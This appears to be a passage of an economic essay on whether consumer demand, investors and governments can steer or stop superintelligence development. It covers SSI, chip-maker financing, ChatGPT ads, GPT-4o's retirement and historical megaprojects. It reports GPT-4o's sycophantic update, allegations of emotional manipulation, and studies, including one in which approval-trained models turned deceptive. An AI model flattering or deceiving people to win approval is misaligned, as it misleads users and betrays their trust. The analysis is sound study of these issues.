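Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) says they wanted to build a superintelligence that would benefit humanity, without the distraction of revenue targets and product launches. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". OpenAI and Anthropic sell each model to help pay for the next, while SSI planned to go straight to superintelligence without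 selling earlier models.

In 2025 SSI raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue and no product, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). Its backers include the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and Greenoaks, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. That year Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Meta also reportedly tried to buy SSI, which declined.

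The largest known investment came in July 2026, when the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced a "substantial" investment in SSI after getting what it called rare access to the company's research. Neither company disclosed the sum, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that the deal was worth $5 billion. SSI expected the money to increase its compute tenfold within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes a post in which SSI explained the timing: "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." SSI has raised more than $7 billion in total, according to SiliconANGLE, though it is unclear whether that figure includes all of NVIDIA's money.

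In August there were signs that SSI might soon release a product. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards one. One of them, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, said that a first language model was days away. Rumours followed of a model that keeps learning after training. But in late October, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) reported that SSI had still released no product or public research since its founding.

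Investors paid billions of dollars to SSI, which had served no consumer for more than two years, and the largest known sum came after those two years. Even if Sterling's first claim is right and a superintelligence has no business model, that did not stop them. A forecast that SSI would run out of money for lack of customers would have been wrong so far.

But $7 billion is small for this industry. It would cover about four months of Anthropic's spending on research computing at the early 2026 rate, or eight weeks of the cash OpenAI expects to use up in 2026. If building a superintelligence takes hundreds of billions of dollars, SSI has shown only that investors will pay for the first few per cent without a product. It may cost much less, since SSI is betting on a new research direction, but nobody outside the company can check.

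Other laboratories follow the same pattern. Rojas cites a June 2026 count of more than 40 research-first start-ups that had raised over $40 billion since 2024, most of them with no disclosed revenue. A narrower count includes 29 start-ups with $23 billion in funding, and fewer than 35% of them sold anything. One of them, Flapping Airplanes, was valued at $6 billion with about two dozen staff and no product. But it hopes to train models on less data and get more work out of each chip, which would be worth a lot to companies that already sell AI.

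Even $40 billion over two years is less than the $45 billion OpenAI alone expects to use up in 2026. Most of the money still goes to companies with products.

SSI's backers also expect to be paid. Assuming a 10% chance of success, a ten-year wait and a discount rate of 8%, an investor who buys in at a $32 billion valuation needs SSI to be worth about $690 billion if it succeeds, or more if it sells new shares later. That is half of Anthropic's value in early December 2026, so the bet doesn't require anything close to a machine that takes over the economy. Meta's interest suggests that investors could recover something even if SSI fails, by selling the team and its methods to a larger company.

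For that reason SSI is a good test of investors' patience, but it is poor evidence about whether they would fund a superintelligence that didn't serve human wants. Its investors are paying for one that is supposed to be safe and benefit people, and they presumably expect someone to buy what it produces. If Sutskever announced that the system would never do anything useful for anyone, most of them would probably leave, as the claim predicts, but we don't know because no company has tried to raise money that way.

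### Chip makers that invest in their customers

NVIDIA has more reason than most investors to fund a laboratory without revenue, because the laboratory needs NVIDIA's chips. Globes expects SSI to repay the investment largely by buying those chips. NVIDIA has also invested in two other young AI companies, Flapping Airplanes and Thinking Machines Lab. Along with the Thinking Machines Lab investment, NVIDIA announced a partnership under which the company will install at least a gigawatt of NVIDIA systems. In September 2025 NVIDIA announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

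Suppose NVIDIA invests $5 billion in SSI, and SSI spends all of it on NVIDIA systems that cost $2 billion to make. NVIDIA then has its $5 billion back and owns a $5 billion stake for the $2 billion it spent on manufacturing. That is 60% less than an ordinary investor would pay, so NVIDIA can accept a lower chance of success or a smaller payoff.

That works only if nobody else would have bought the same systems. If another customer would have paid $5 billion for them, NVIDIA has given up that sale and the stake costs it the full $5 billion. So when chips are scarce, investing in customers is no cheaper for NVIDIA than for anyone else. The discount appears when sales are slow, so a chip maker might have more reason to support its customers just as other investors lose interest. It could do so only for a limited time, because in a long slump its sales would fall along with the value of its stakes,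 and its shareholders would want it to keep its cash.

Chip makers may want things other than money. SSI and NVIDIA agreed to work together on NVIDIA's present and future computing platforms, so NVIDIA gets advice from people who think they know what kind of AI comes next. But that advice, too, is valuable to NVIDIA only if it leads to chips that customers buy.

### Profits from advertising and cloud computing

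Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising, has invested in SSI. People who buy advertised products therefore indirectly help finance a laboratory that has never sold anything, much as people who buy running shoes help pay for Meta's computers.

A lot of the money behind frontier AI therefore comes from ordinary wants, which partly supports the premise that resources follow wants. But shoppers have no say in what either company does with the profit. They could cut off this money only by giving up things they want for themselves, and hardly anyone would do that to stop a research project.

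A cloud company that invests in Anthropic can profit without a superintelligence, because it can gain from its shares, from renting computers to Anthropic and from handling Anthropic's sales. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion in cash and the rest dependent on milestones. Amazon has invested $13 billion and may add up to $20 billion. Anthropic is also one of the cloud companies' largest customers. Kahn reports that it has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI for computing. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

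Pressure from their own shareholders could make these companies stop. AI shares fell at the end of October after several large technology companies reported or forecast less capital spending than analysts expected. Spending less is an ordinary response to doubts about returns, and some of the spending might resume if returns improved. Meta and Alphabet could also keep paying after outside investors had given up, since their advertising profits don't depend on the research succeeding.

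### Lenders and the Bank of England's warning

A shareholder in a successful superintelligence company might become enormously rich, but a lender would earn only the agreed interest, so lenders care mostly about the chance of losing their money. If a project had a 10% chance of repaying a one-year loan and would otherwise repay nothing, a lender who wanted 8% on average would have to charge 980% interest. Nobody makes loans like that, so companies making pure research bets sell shares instead.

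Companies with income from outside AI can borrow easily. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. Their lenders are relying on existing sales of advertising, software and cloud services as much as on AI. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, but it and Anthropic both plan to borrow more. Debt ties AI spending to ordinary business more closely than shares do, because lenders want to see income that doesn't depend on a breakthrough.

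The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its Financial Stability Report. It warned that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect. In one circular arrangement, a chip maker such as NVIDIA invests in an AI laboratory, the laboratory promises to rent computers from a cloud company, and the cloud company borrows to buy chips from the chip maker. Each step looks like a sale or an asset in somebody's accounts. If the laboratory cannot pay its rent, the cloud company still owes its lenders, and the chip maker loses both a customer and an investment.

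This is a more plausible way for the funding to stop than a refusal by consumers. If one large borrower failed, lenders might stop funding good and bad projects alike. But the Bank is concerned with the stability of the financial system, and it does not predict when a crisis would happen or judge whether the technology works. A crash could delay a superintelligence by years and still leave the chips, buildings and research for someone else to buy cheaply.

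Anthropic's figures partly reduce the worry about circularity. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about $2.08 in revenue for each dollar of compute. Tully also reports that Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 the previous September. If these are mostly ordinary companies with their own income, a lot of money enters the circle from outside. But they could leave if the price of AI services fell or a cheaper model did the same work, and Anthropic would still have commitments based on today's demand.

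In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money pays for imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom, the total is about 0.6%. These estimates help show how much damage a sudden stop would do. Furman expects the construction to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history, but finds the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

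If Furman is right, the US economy does not yet need the boom very much. A collapse could still hurt more than these percentages suggest, because they leave out the losses that the Bank of England says would spread through banks and pension funds. Furman's estimate also shows that AI investment is far from replacing household demand. In the simplest version of Imas's model, a gain of 0.3% would offset a shift of only about a sixth of a percentage point of national income from workers to owners.

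### Governments

Sterling's second claim was that no major power group wanted a superintelligence. Governments could prove him wrong even if every private investor lost interest, because a state can pay for something without expecting a profit, as it does for armies. So far, the states in this record have mostly been investors and buyers of infrastructure.

The investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates are leading OpenAI's latest round, at a time when others are reducing their commitments. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI seeks $20 billion after cutting funding target, FT says* describes a consortium that appears to include MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi. The news reports do not give the investors' reasons. Perhaps these investors cared less about an early return, or perhaps they thought the price was right.

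Saudi Arabia's stated purpose is broader. NVIDIA describes its work with HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, as building infrastructure for the country's people and companies "to realize the bold vision of the Kingdom". A government with this kind of national ambition doesn't need a profit by a certain date. The ambition can end with a change of ruler, a low oil price or a war, which have little to do with how well the AI performs. But a data centre that serves Saudi companies also serves their customers, and neither country has announced that it wants a superintelligence for its own sake.

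A government can also cause problems for a company. Anthropic's prospectus lists its legal fight with the US Department of War as a risk. A laboratory with no consumers may be able to get military money, but the military will want a say in what the laboratory builds, so it can redirect a system just as consumers can.

### Memory chips and cheap phones

Households are already losing resources to AI without choosing to. Phones, laptops and data centres all draw on a limited supply of memory chips. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's December 2026 article *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%, then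 fall again in 2027.

Cheap phones are affected most. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Many people use their phones to talk to their families, find work and watch films, so a phone serves base desires about as directly as any electronic product can. The buyers of cheap phones also have the fewest votes in Hutt's sense, and AI companies can outbid them with money from investors who expect profits years from now.

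This counts against the premise that resources follow people's wants, but less than it first seems. Much of the memory will run chatbots and coding assistants that people and businesses pay for, so for that share, one group of customers is outbidding another. The rest will train models that nobody has bought yet. Four fifths of Anthropic's computing costs go to future models, but Anthropic may be unusual, and costs are only a rough guide to where memory chips go.

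The shortage does show how little an ordinary buyer can do about it. Someone angry about the price can refuse to buy a new phone, but that leaves more memory for the data centres.

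## The product record: what revenue pulls AI towards

People who can't keep memory chips out of data centres might still influence what the data centres run. The redirection prediction is that companies will build what customers already want, because they need customers.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, gives a general reason to expect this. He argues that if developers learn to make AI do what its users intend, people will mostly use it to increase their own consumption. In the 2019 figures he cites, a typical American household spent 3.1% of its budget on gifts and charity, and nearly all the rest on itself. He thinks an AI that worked for the good of all humanity would sell badly, because employers want workers who work for them. He doesn't welcome this, but he expects people to keep putting selfish wants ahead of moral concerns, as most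 do now when they eat meat despite disliking causing animals to suffer.

One reply is that selfish wants are limited. Someone who becomes a thousand times richer will not eat a thousand times as much, so a very rich society might spend most of its resources on moral aims, which can absorb any amount of money. Barnett answers that people today are already many times richer than their ancestors and don't obviously give away a larger share. The historical evidence so far supports him, but nobody in history has been as rich as the people in this scenario.

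Neither view supports the claim that people would stop paying for a superintelligence. If wants run out, as they do on Imas's island, the rich have resources to spare for a machine nobody needs, and if wants are endless, people will keep paying for more capable AI to satisfy them. Barnett also describes how people would use AI that obeys them, whereas the redirection prediction is about what companies build to earn money, and their products are better evidence of that.

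### Advertising in ChatGPT

Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI would test ads below ChatGPT's answers for American users on the free or $8-a-month Go plan. The ads began on 9 February. By the end of August they ran in more than 40 countries and their revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT then had more than a billion weekly users. The annual rate reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, but EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the last figure may be a seasonal peak.

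Ads are growing fast but are still a small part of OpenAI's business. At the end of November the company's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, so ads made up 4% of it at the pre-holiday rate and 6% at the peak. Meta earns about twenty times as much from advertising in one quarter as ChatGPT would in a year at its Cyber Monday pace.

AlgeriaTech's *The Fastest Ad Platform Launch in History* (2026) cites OpenAI projections of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. If the annualized rate never fell during 2026, it was at most $1 billion until the end of August, $2 billion until the end of November and $3 billion in December. At those maximum rates, ads would bring in about $1.3 billion in 2026, roughly half the projection.

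Advertising connects AI to base desires more directly than most of OpenAI's revenue does. Someone planning a kitchen asks ChatGPT about tiles, sees an ad for tiles and perhaps buys some. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence the answers, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that it also promises to always offer a plan without ads. Even if OpenAI keeps both promises, advertising gives it a new reason to want people to use ChatGPT for shopping and to return often.

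*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a reason can distort what people want. A person wants meaningful connection, which the platform measures as daily active users, advertisers as ad impressions, and investors as quarterly revenue. Each measure leaves out something the person cared about, until a lonely person who scrolls all night looks like a satisfied customer. ChatGPT's ads may be less prone to this than a social media feed. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or results rather than for showing the ad, so a quick, useful answer that leads to a purchase can earn more than an hour of idle chat.

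### Companions, sexual content and video

Other products appeal to base desires more openly. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added companion characters to its chatbot Grok, including Ani, an animated woman who flirts with the user. Many young people use AI as a companion, whether or not a company sells it for that purpose. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's November 2026 report, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

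The demand is real, but "had used" includes people who tried it only once. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, which suggests that most were not replacing people with software. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but we can't tell from this kind of survey whether lonely people look for AI friends or AI friends make people lonelier. If AI friends do make people lonelier, companies could earn more by strengthening the want they serve, much as Galbraith suspected advertisers of doing.

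OpenAI has made less progress with sexual content. In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. At the end of January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it was still "making progress toward" a version for adults and had introduced software to estimate which users were under 18. In March it reportedly shelved the erotica plan indefinitely.

Video had a similar history. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and scrolling through them. Sora passed a million downloads in under five days. But in March 2026, while concentrating on coding and business customers, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

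If revenue pulled the leading companies mainly towards base desires, erotica and endless video would be obvious products, and OpenAI had the users to sell them to. But video takes a lot of compute, and business customers may pay more to use the same chips. Erotica carries legal risks and could put off corporate customers. Smaller companies may well serve these markets instead. Erotica and endless video would then be a side business of the AI industry and would not determine what its most capable systems do.

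### The model that users wanted back

GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model for over a year after its release in May 2024, and its history shows in unusual detail how users' approval affects a model.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, so that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had limited flattery.

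Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from its own monitoring and from the feedback of a much larger group of users. It began restoring the old version on 28 April.

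Users' disapproval helped to reverse the flattery that users' approval had encouraged. The people who disapproved were partly different from those who had approved, but the same person can also enjoy each compliment and still dislike an assistant that compliments everything. Thumbs-up ratings can miss that dislike because each one records only the reaction to a single answer.

Users pushed the other way a few months later, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. They filled Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit with complaints that GPT-5 was worse and pleas to bring GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing and reports that some users had become attached to the model.

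The Chinese article *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (凤凰网, 2026) calls the August reversal the campaign's only victory. In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT was passing emotional conversations to a different model even when they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI called this a safety measure and kept it. Families had begun suing the company that August, and in November seven more lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

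On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". It also disputed the 0.1% figure, because ChatGPT kept switching people to newer models and free users could not choose GPT-4o. Some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026).

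OpenAI went ahead. About thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters on 28 February. By October, 23,930 people had signed the main petition, and the campaigners were asking for less. Some wanted OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that other people could run it. Others asked only for a promise not to delete them. 凤凰网 reports that the company had not replied. GPT-4o remained available to software developers, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 2027 as the end of that access.

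The campaigners had little economic power. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 0.1% of them would be 500,000 people. If each paid $20 a month, they would have brought in $120 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Most of them probably stayed after OpenAI removed the model, so the company would have lost less than that.

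These users did change later models. OpenAI wrote that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a warmer personality and settings for tone and enthusiasm. This is the clearest case of redirection in the product record, because ordinary users altered the behaviour of a leading company's main models. But OpenAI made the models friendlier without slowing its work on more capable systems.

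The episode also gives the claim some support. These customers preferred an older, less capable model because they valued its familiar voice more than the extra intelligence of its successors. If every customer had felt that way, OpenAI would have struggled to fund GPT-5 from subscriptions. It could retire GPT-4o because nearly everyone else had switched to newer models.

### How training on approval rewards pleasing answers

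A chatbot begins as a base model trained to predict text. Developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate program learns to score answers the way those people would, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If those people like agreement, the program learns to give it high scores.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised version of the method, training changes the probability of each answer so that

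new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*),

where *r* is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user has stated a false belief, and the base model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. The people comparing answers prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. A standard scoring model turns odds of 60 to 40 into a difference in scores of ln 1.5, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 1.5. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another, the fraction that agree after training is

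0.2 × 1.5^β / (0.2 × 1.5^β + 0.8).

The model then agrees with the false belief 27% of the time at β = 1, 46% at β = 3 and 65% at β = 5, so a mild preference among the raters becomes a strong tendency in the model. If the raters had preferred corrections by the same margin, the model would agree only 3% of the time at β = 5. The result also depends on the base model's starting rate. If that had been only 1%, the rate after training would be just 7% at β = 5.

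Shapira and colleagues found that scoring programs often gave agreement higher scores, and that this shifted behaviour in all the set-ups they tried. They also show that the smallest correction that would prevent the increase is a penalty on agreement. In the example, subtracting ln 1.5 from the score of every agreeing answer would keep the fraction at 20%. So a company can prevent the increase, but it has to be able to recognise agreement with a false belief.

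Training on approval does not explain all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished assistants, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They put a wrong claim in front of a question, or let the model answer and then objected. Every base model already gave weight to the claim, and gave it more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable person. When someone merely objected, base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave in more often than its base.

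Some of the models that gave in had only learned to imitate example answers and had not yet been trained on people's preferences. Training on preferences can strengthen the habit of giving in, but some of it develops before that stage.

A controlled study shows what happens when the approval comes from customers. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained language models to win over simulated audiences and measured how their behaviour changed:

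| Task | Gain in success | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models became less honest despite instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were also language models, so the exact figures may not hold for people. But a real company would still have a reason to tolerate the dishonesty, since it gains the extra sales while its customers bear most of the harm.

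This matters for the claim because a system can please people without serving them. Redirection is supposed to turn a system towards what people want, but revenue and approval are only signs that it has done so. A system capable enough to produce those signs more easily by flattery or deception could keep its funding while serving people badly.

### Coding and business customers

Businesses pay for different things, and they already supply most of Anthropic's revenue, largely for coding and other office work. OpenAI is pursuing the same customers, and its revenue from businesses doubled in annual terms in the third quarter of 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

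OpenAI's total revenue then stopped growing. It was about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below the company's own expectations. Forlini reports that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model and did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) adds that existing customers had not increased their spending.

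A 20% shortfall means OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion a year and fell $12.5 billion short. That gap is over four times what ChatGPT's ads bring in, even at their holiday peak. Not all of it comes from disappointed programmers, but a company looking at these figures would rather improve its model's coding than its casual conversation.

Business demand for AI is derived demand, so it does not show that human wants have lost control. A bank pays for coding help because it wants a better app, and it wants a better app because its customers want to send money to their children. A defender of the claim can count nearly all of Anthropic's business revenue as coming from base desires, one or two steps removed. The revenue would refute the claim only if it continued after households had stopped buying what these businesses sell, and nobody has been able to observe that.

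The revenue is evidence that serving human wants does not lead away from superintelligence. A bank needs a model that can work on a large program for days, find its own mistakes and try something else. An AI company needs almost the same model to automate its research. So customers are paying to improve the skill that matters most for building the next system.

AI companies also use a lot of this capability themselves. Most of Anthropic's spending on computing goes to future models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, as much as a $20-a-month subscriber pays in ten years. The computing costs OpenAI less than that, but the same chips could have served paying customers.

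### Hundreds of mathematics papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that they solve or make progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's November post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

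Hardly any consumer would buy one of these manuscripts, and OpenAI gave them away. At first sight this contradicts the claim, because a very capable system was working on something that feeds, amuses or comforts almost nobody.

However, the release may have cost OpenAI little. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Mowshowitz writes that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The main expense was the model, and OpenAI had other reasons to build it. Mathematics is also convenient for training and testing reasoning, because a computer can check many of the answers, and better reasoning improves the code that businesses buy. The release was also good publicity, since a company that needs investors gains from showing that its unreleased model can do what almost no person can.

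The manuscripts show that OpenAI can do some work that has no buyers, even though it still needs revenue. If customers had firm control over its most capable model, OpenAI would presumably have put that model on sale before using it to solve the mathematics problems.

### How deep the pull goes

Revenue has changed what AI companies sell, adding ads under ChatGPT's answers and a warmer tone to newer models. But most of these changes are superficial. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025, and each changed the post-training while the company kept developing new models. Engineers can adapt the same underlying model to flirt, sell tiles or prove theorems.

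Business revenue has a deeper effect on AI because it rewards companies for making their best models better at long, difficult tasks. Without it, those models' coding ability would probably have improved more slowly. But the companies wanted that ability anyway. Since customer demand and research goals favor the same work, the record can't show which would take priority if they conflicted. The closest thing to such a conflict was over compute, and Sora, a popular consumer product, lost.

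The best counterargument is that the pull of revenue is still growing. If ads brought in $100 billion a year by 2030, OpenAI would have far more to lose by neglecting what ordinary people want. But Meta is trying to build a superintelligence even though it has depended on advertising for much longer.

Redirection is therefore a reasonable description of the products and a poor one of the companies' aims.

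### Paying for benefit

Some researchers want revenue to follow people's interests more closely. Edelman and colleagues argue that markets and AI training are both wrong to treat a choice as evidence of what is good for the person who makes it. They say a record of choices can't be used to distinguish love from addiction, or a considered decision from a passing impulse. Their examples include training on human preferences and feeds that maximise engagement.

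They want to replace it with what they call thick models of value, which also represent why something matters to a person. An assistant with such a model might infer that someone who asks about health wants energy to play with their children rather than the longest possible life. They also propose using these models for "meaning-preserving economic mechanisms", including AI intermediaries in markets. These could act for many buyers and pay suppliers by results. A companion app, for example, might earn more if its users felt less lonely after six months, but not for keeping them talking longer.

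That would remove the reward for making people lonelier. But somebody has to measure loneliness, and a supplier paid according to the result has a reason to influence it. An app that people trust could persuade them that they feel better, a tactic that *Moloch's Bargain* gives reason to expect. Edelman and colleagues accept that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Companies that profit from engagement also have little reason to adopt it unless their customers or the law require it.

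Even a perfect version would control only how companies earn their money. A company paid only for making people's lives better could still spend its profit on a superintelligence, and if it did its job well, it would have more profit to spend.

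## The historical record: long projects that were fed and projects that were cut

Companies have been paying for frontier AI for only a few years, so their accounts can't show how long funders will wait. Governments have waited much longer for other projects, including some that did almost nothing for anyone's food, comfort or companionship. If funding depends on serving everyday wants, these projects should have struggled for money.

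| Project | Main funder | Cost | Wait for the promised result | Support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | US government | $25.8 billion | 8 years | Most Americans thought it not worth the money | Six Moon landings, then closure |
| LIGO | US National Science Foundation | $361 million, 1992–2003 | 23 years | Science boards in favour, some astronomers against | First detection in 2015 |
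| Superconducting Super Collider | US government and Texas | $2 billion spent of about $11 billion | No result | House 331–92 in favour in 1989, 282–143 against in 1993 | Cancelled |
| ITER | Europe and six other members | €23.3 billion for Europe's part of construction | 32 years, if the current schedule holds | Members restated their support in 2026 | Still under construction |
| British AI research | Science Research Council | Small | No result | A damning official review | Deep cuts after 1973 |
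| Fifth Generation | Japan's trade ministry | About $400 million | No result in 10 years | Great excitement at first, few buyers at the end | Ended, and the ministry turned to a different programme |

ITER's cost is in 2025 prices and the others are in the money of the time.

### Apollo

In April 1961 President Kennedy asked whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon, and eight years later it got there first. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. NASA received roughly 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo's funding peaked at about $42 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, which is close to the cash OpenAI expects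 to burn in 2026.

In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, Launius (2003) found that more than half of the public thought Apollo justified its cost at only one point, in July 1969, the month of the first landing, when 53% did. SpaceRef's *Poll* describes a Harris poll from two years earlier in which 34% thought the space programme was worth $4 billion a year and 54% did not. The New Atlantis reports that in April 1970, 39% considered the landing worth the money and 56% did not.

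These polls may overstate the opposition, because mentioning the price reminds people of other uses for the money. In the summer of 1965, a third of the public wanted to cut the space budget, 16% wanted to increase it, and about half chose neither. Many people apparently thought Apollo was poor value but didn't much mind paying for it. Launius concludes that the United States went to the Moon "not because the public clamored for it" but for Cold War reasons.

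NASA's funding began to shrink before anyone had landed on the Moon. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, dates the peak in NASA's appropriations to fiscal 1965, at $5.25 billion. Two years later, with the Vietnam war growing and a large deficit expected, Congress cut $517 million from NASA's request for fiscal 1968. But politicians mostly spared the first landing and cut what was planned to come after it. In 1970 NASA cancelled three of the planned landings. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA stated that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more funding.

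Weak public support helped to end Apollo, but only after the program had met Kennedy's goal. This is some evidence against the blocking prediction, because a superintelligence might need outside money only until it works, in which case opposition this slow would come too late.

### LIGO

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for tiny ripples in space from violent events such as colliding black holes, and its findings have no known household use. Each of its two sites splits a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms and checks whether a passing wave has changed their lengths.

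The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, began paying in small steps in the 1970s for the work that led to LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. Thorne and Weiss, two of LIGO's founders, recall that in 1980 the NSF funded one prototype with 40-metre arms, another with 1.5-metre arms, and a study of what a full-sized detector would cost. According to LIGO's timeline, the NSF's board approved construction in 1990. The NSF's grant record lists $360.7 million for the period from March 1992 to June 2003.

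Builders finished the sites in 1999, but the detectors took another seven years to reach the sensitivity their designers wanted, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). Even then, they found nothing until they were upgraded. The first detection came in September 2015, 23 years after construction funding began.

The foundation's patience is less surprising given what it had agreed to. The 1990 proposal described a first set of detectors followed by better ones, so a first run that detected nothing did not break a promise. The sums were also modest. Even without adjusting for inflation, the whole eleven-year grant would have paid for about a month of the space programme at $4 billion a year.

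### The Superconducting Super Collider

American physicists wanted to build a ring of magnets 87 kilometres around, under the Texas plains, and smash protons together in it. They hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass. In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331–92 to go ahead, according to Riordan's *A bridge too far* (2016).

The collider's price then rose. *Looking Back* (1993), which the American Institute of Physics published days after the project ended, gives an initial figure of a little over $4 billion. In 1989 a senior official said the government would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all. By 1993 the energy secretary was telling Congress to expect a price just under $11 billion.

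The House voted 232–181 to kill the Superconducting Super Collider in 1992, but the Senate saved it. In June 1993 the House voted against it again, by a wider margin of 280–150 (AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993)). On 19 October the House voted 282–143 to end the project, and this time the Senate agreed. Crews had dug 11 of the 54 miles of tunnel (Los Angeles Times, *House of Representatives*). Congress set aside $640 million to start closing the site.

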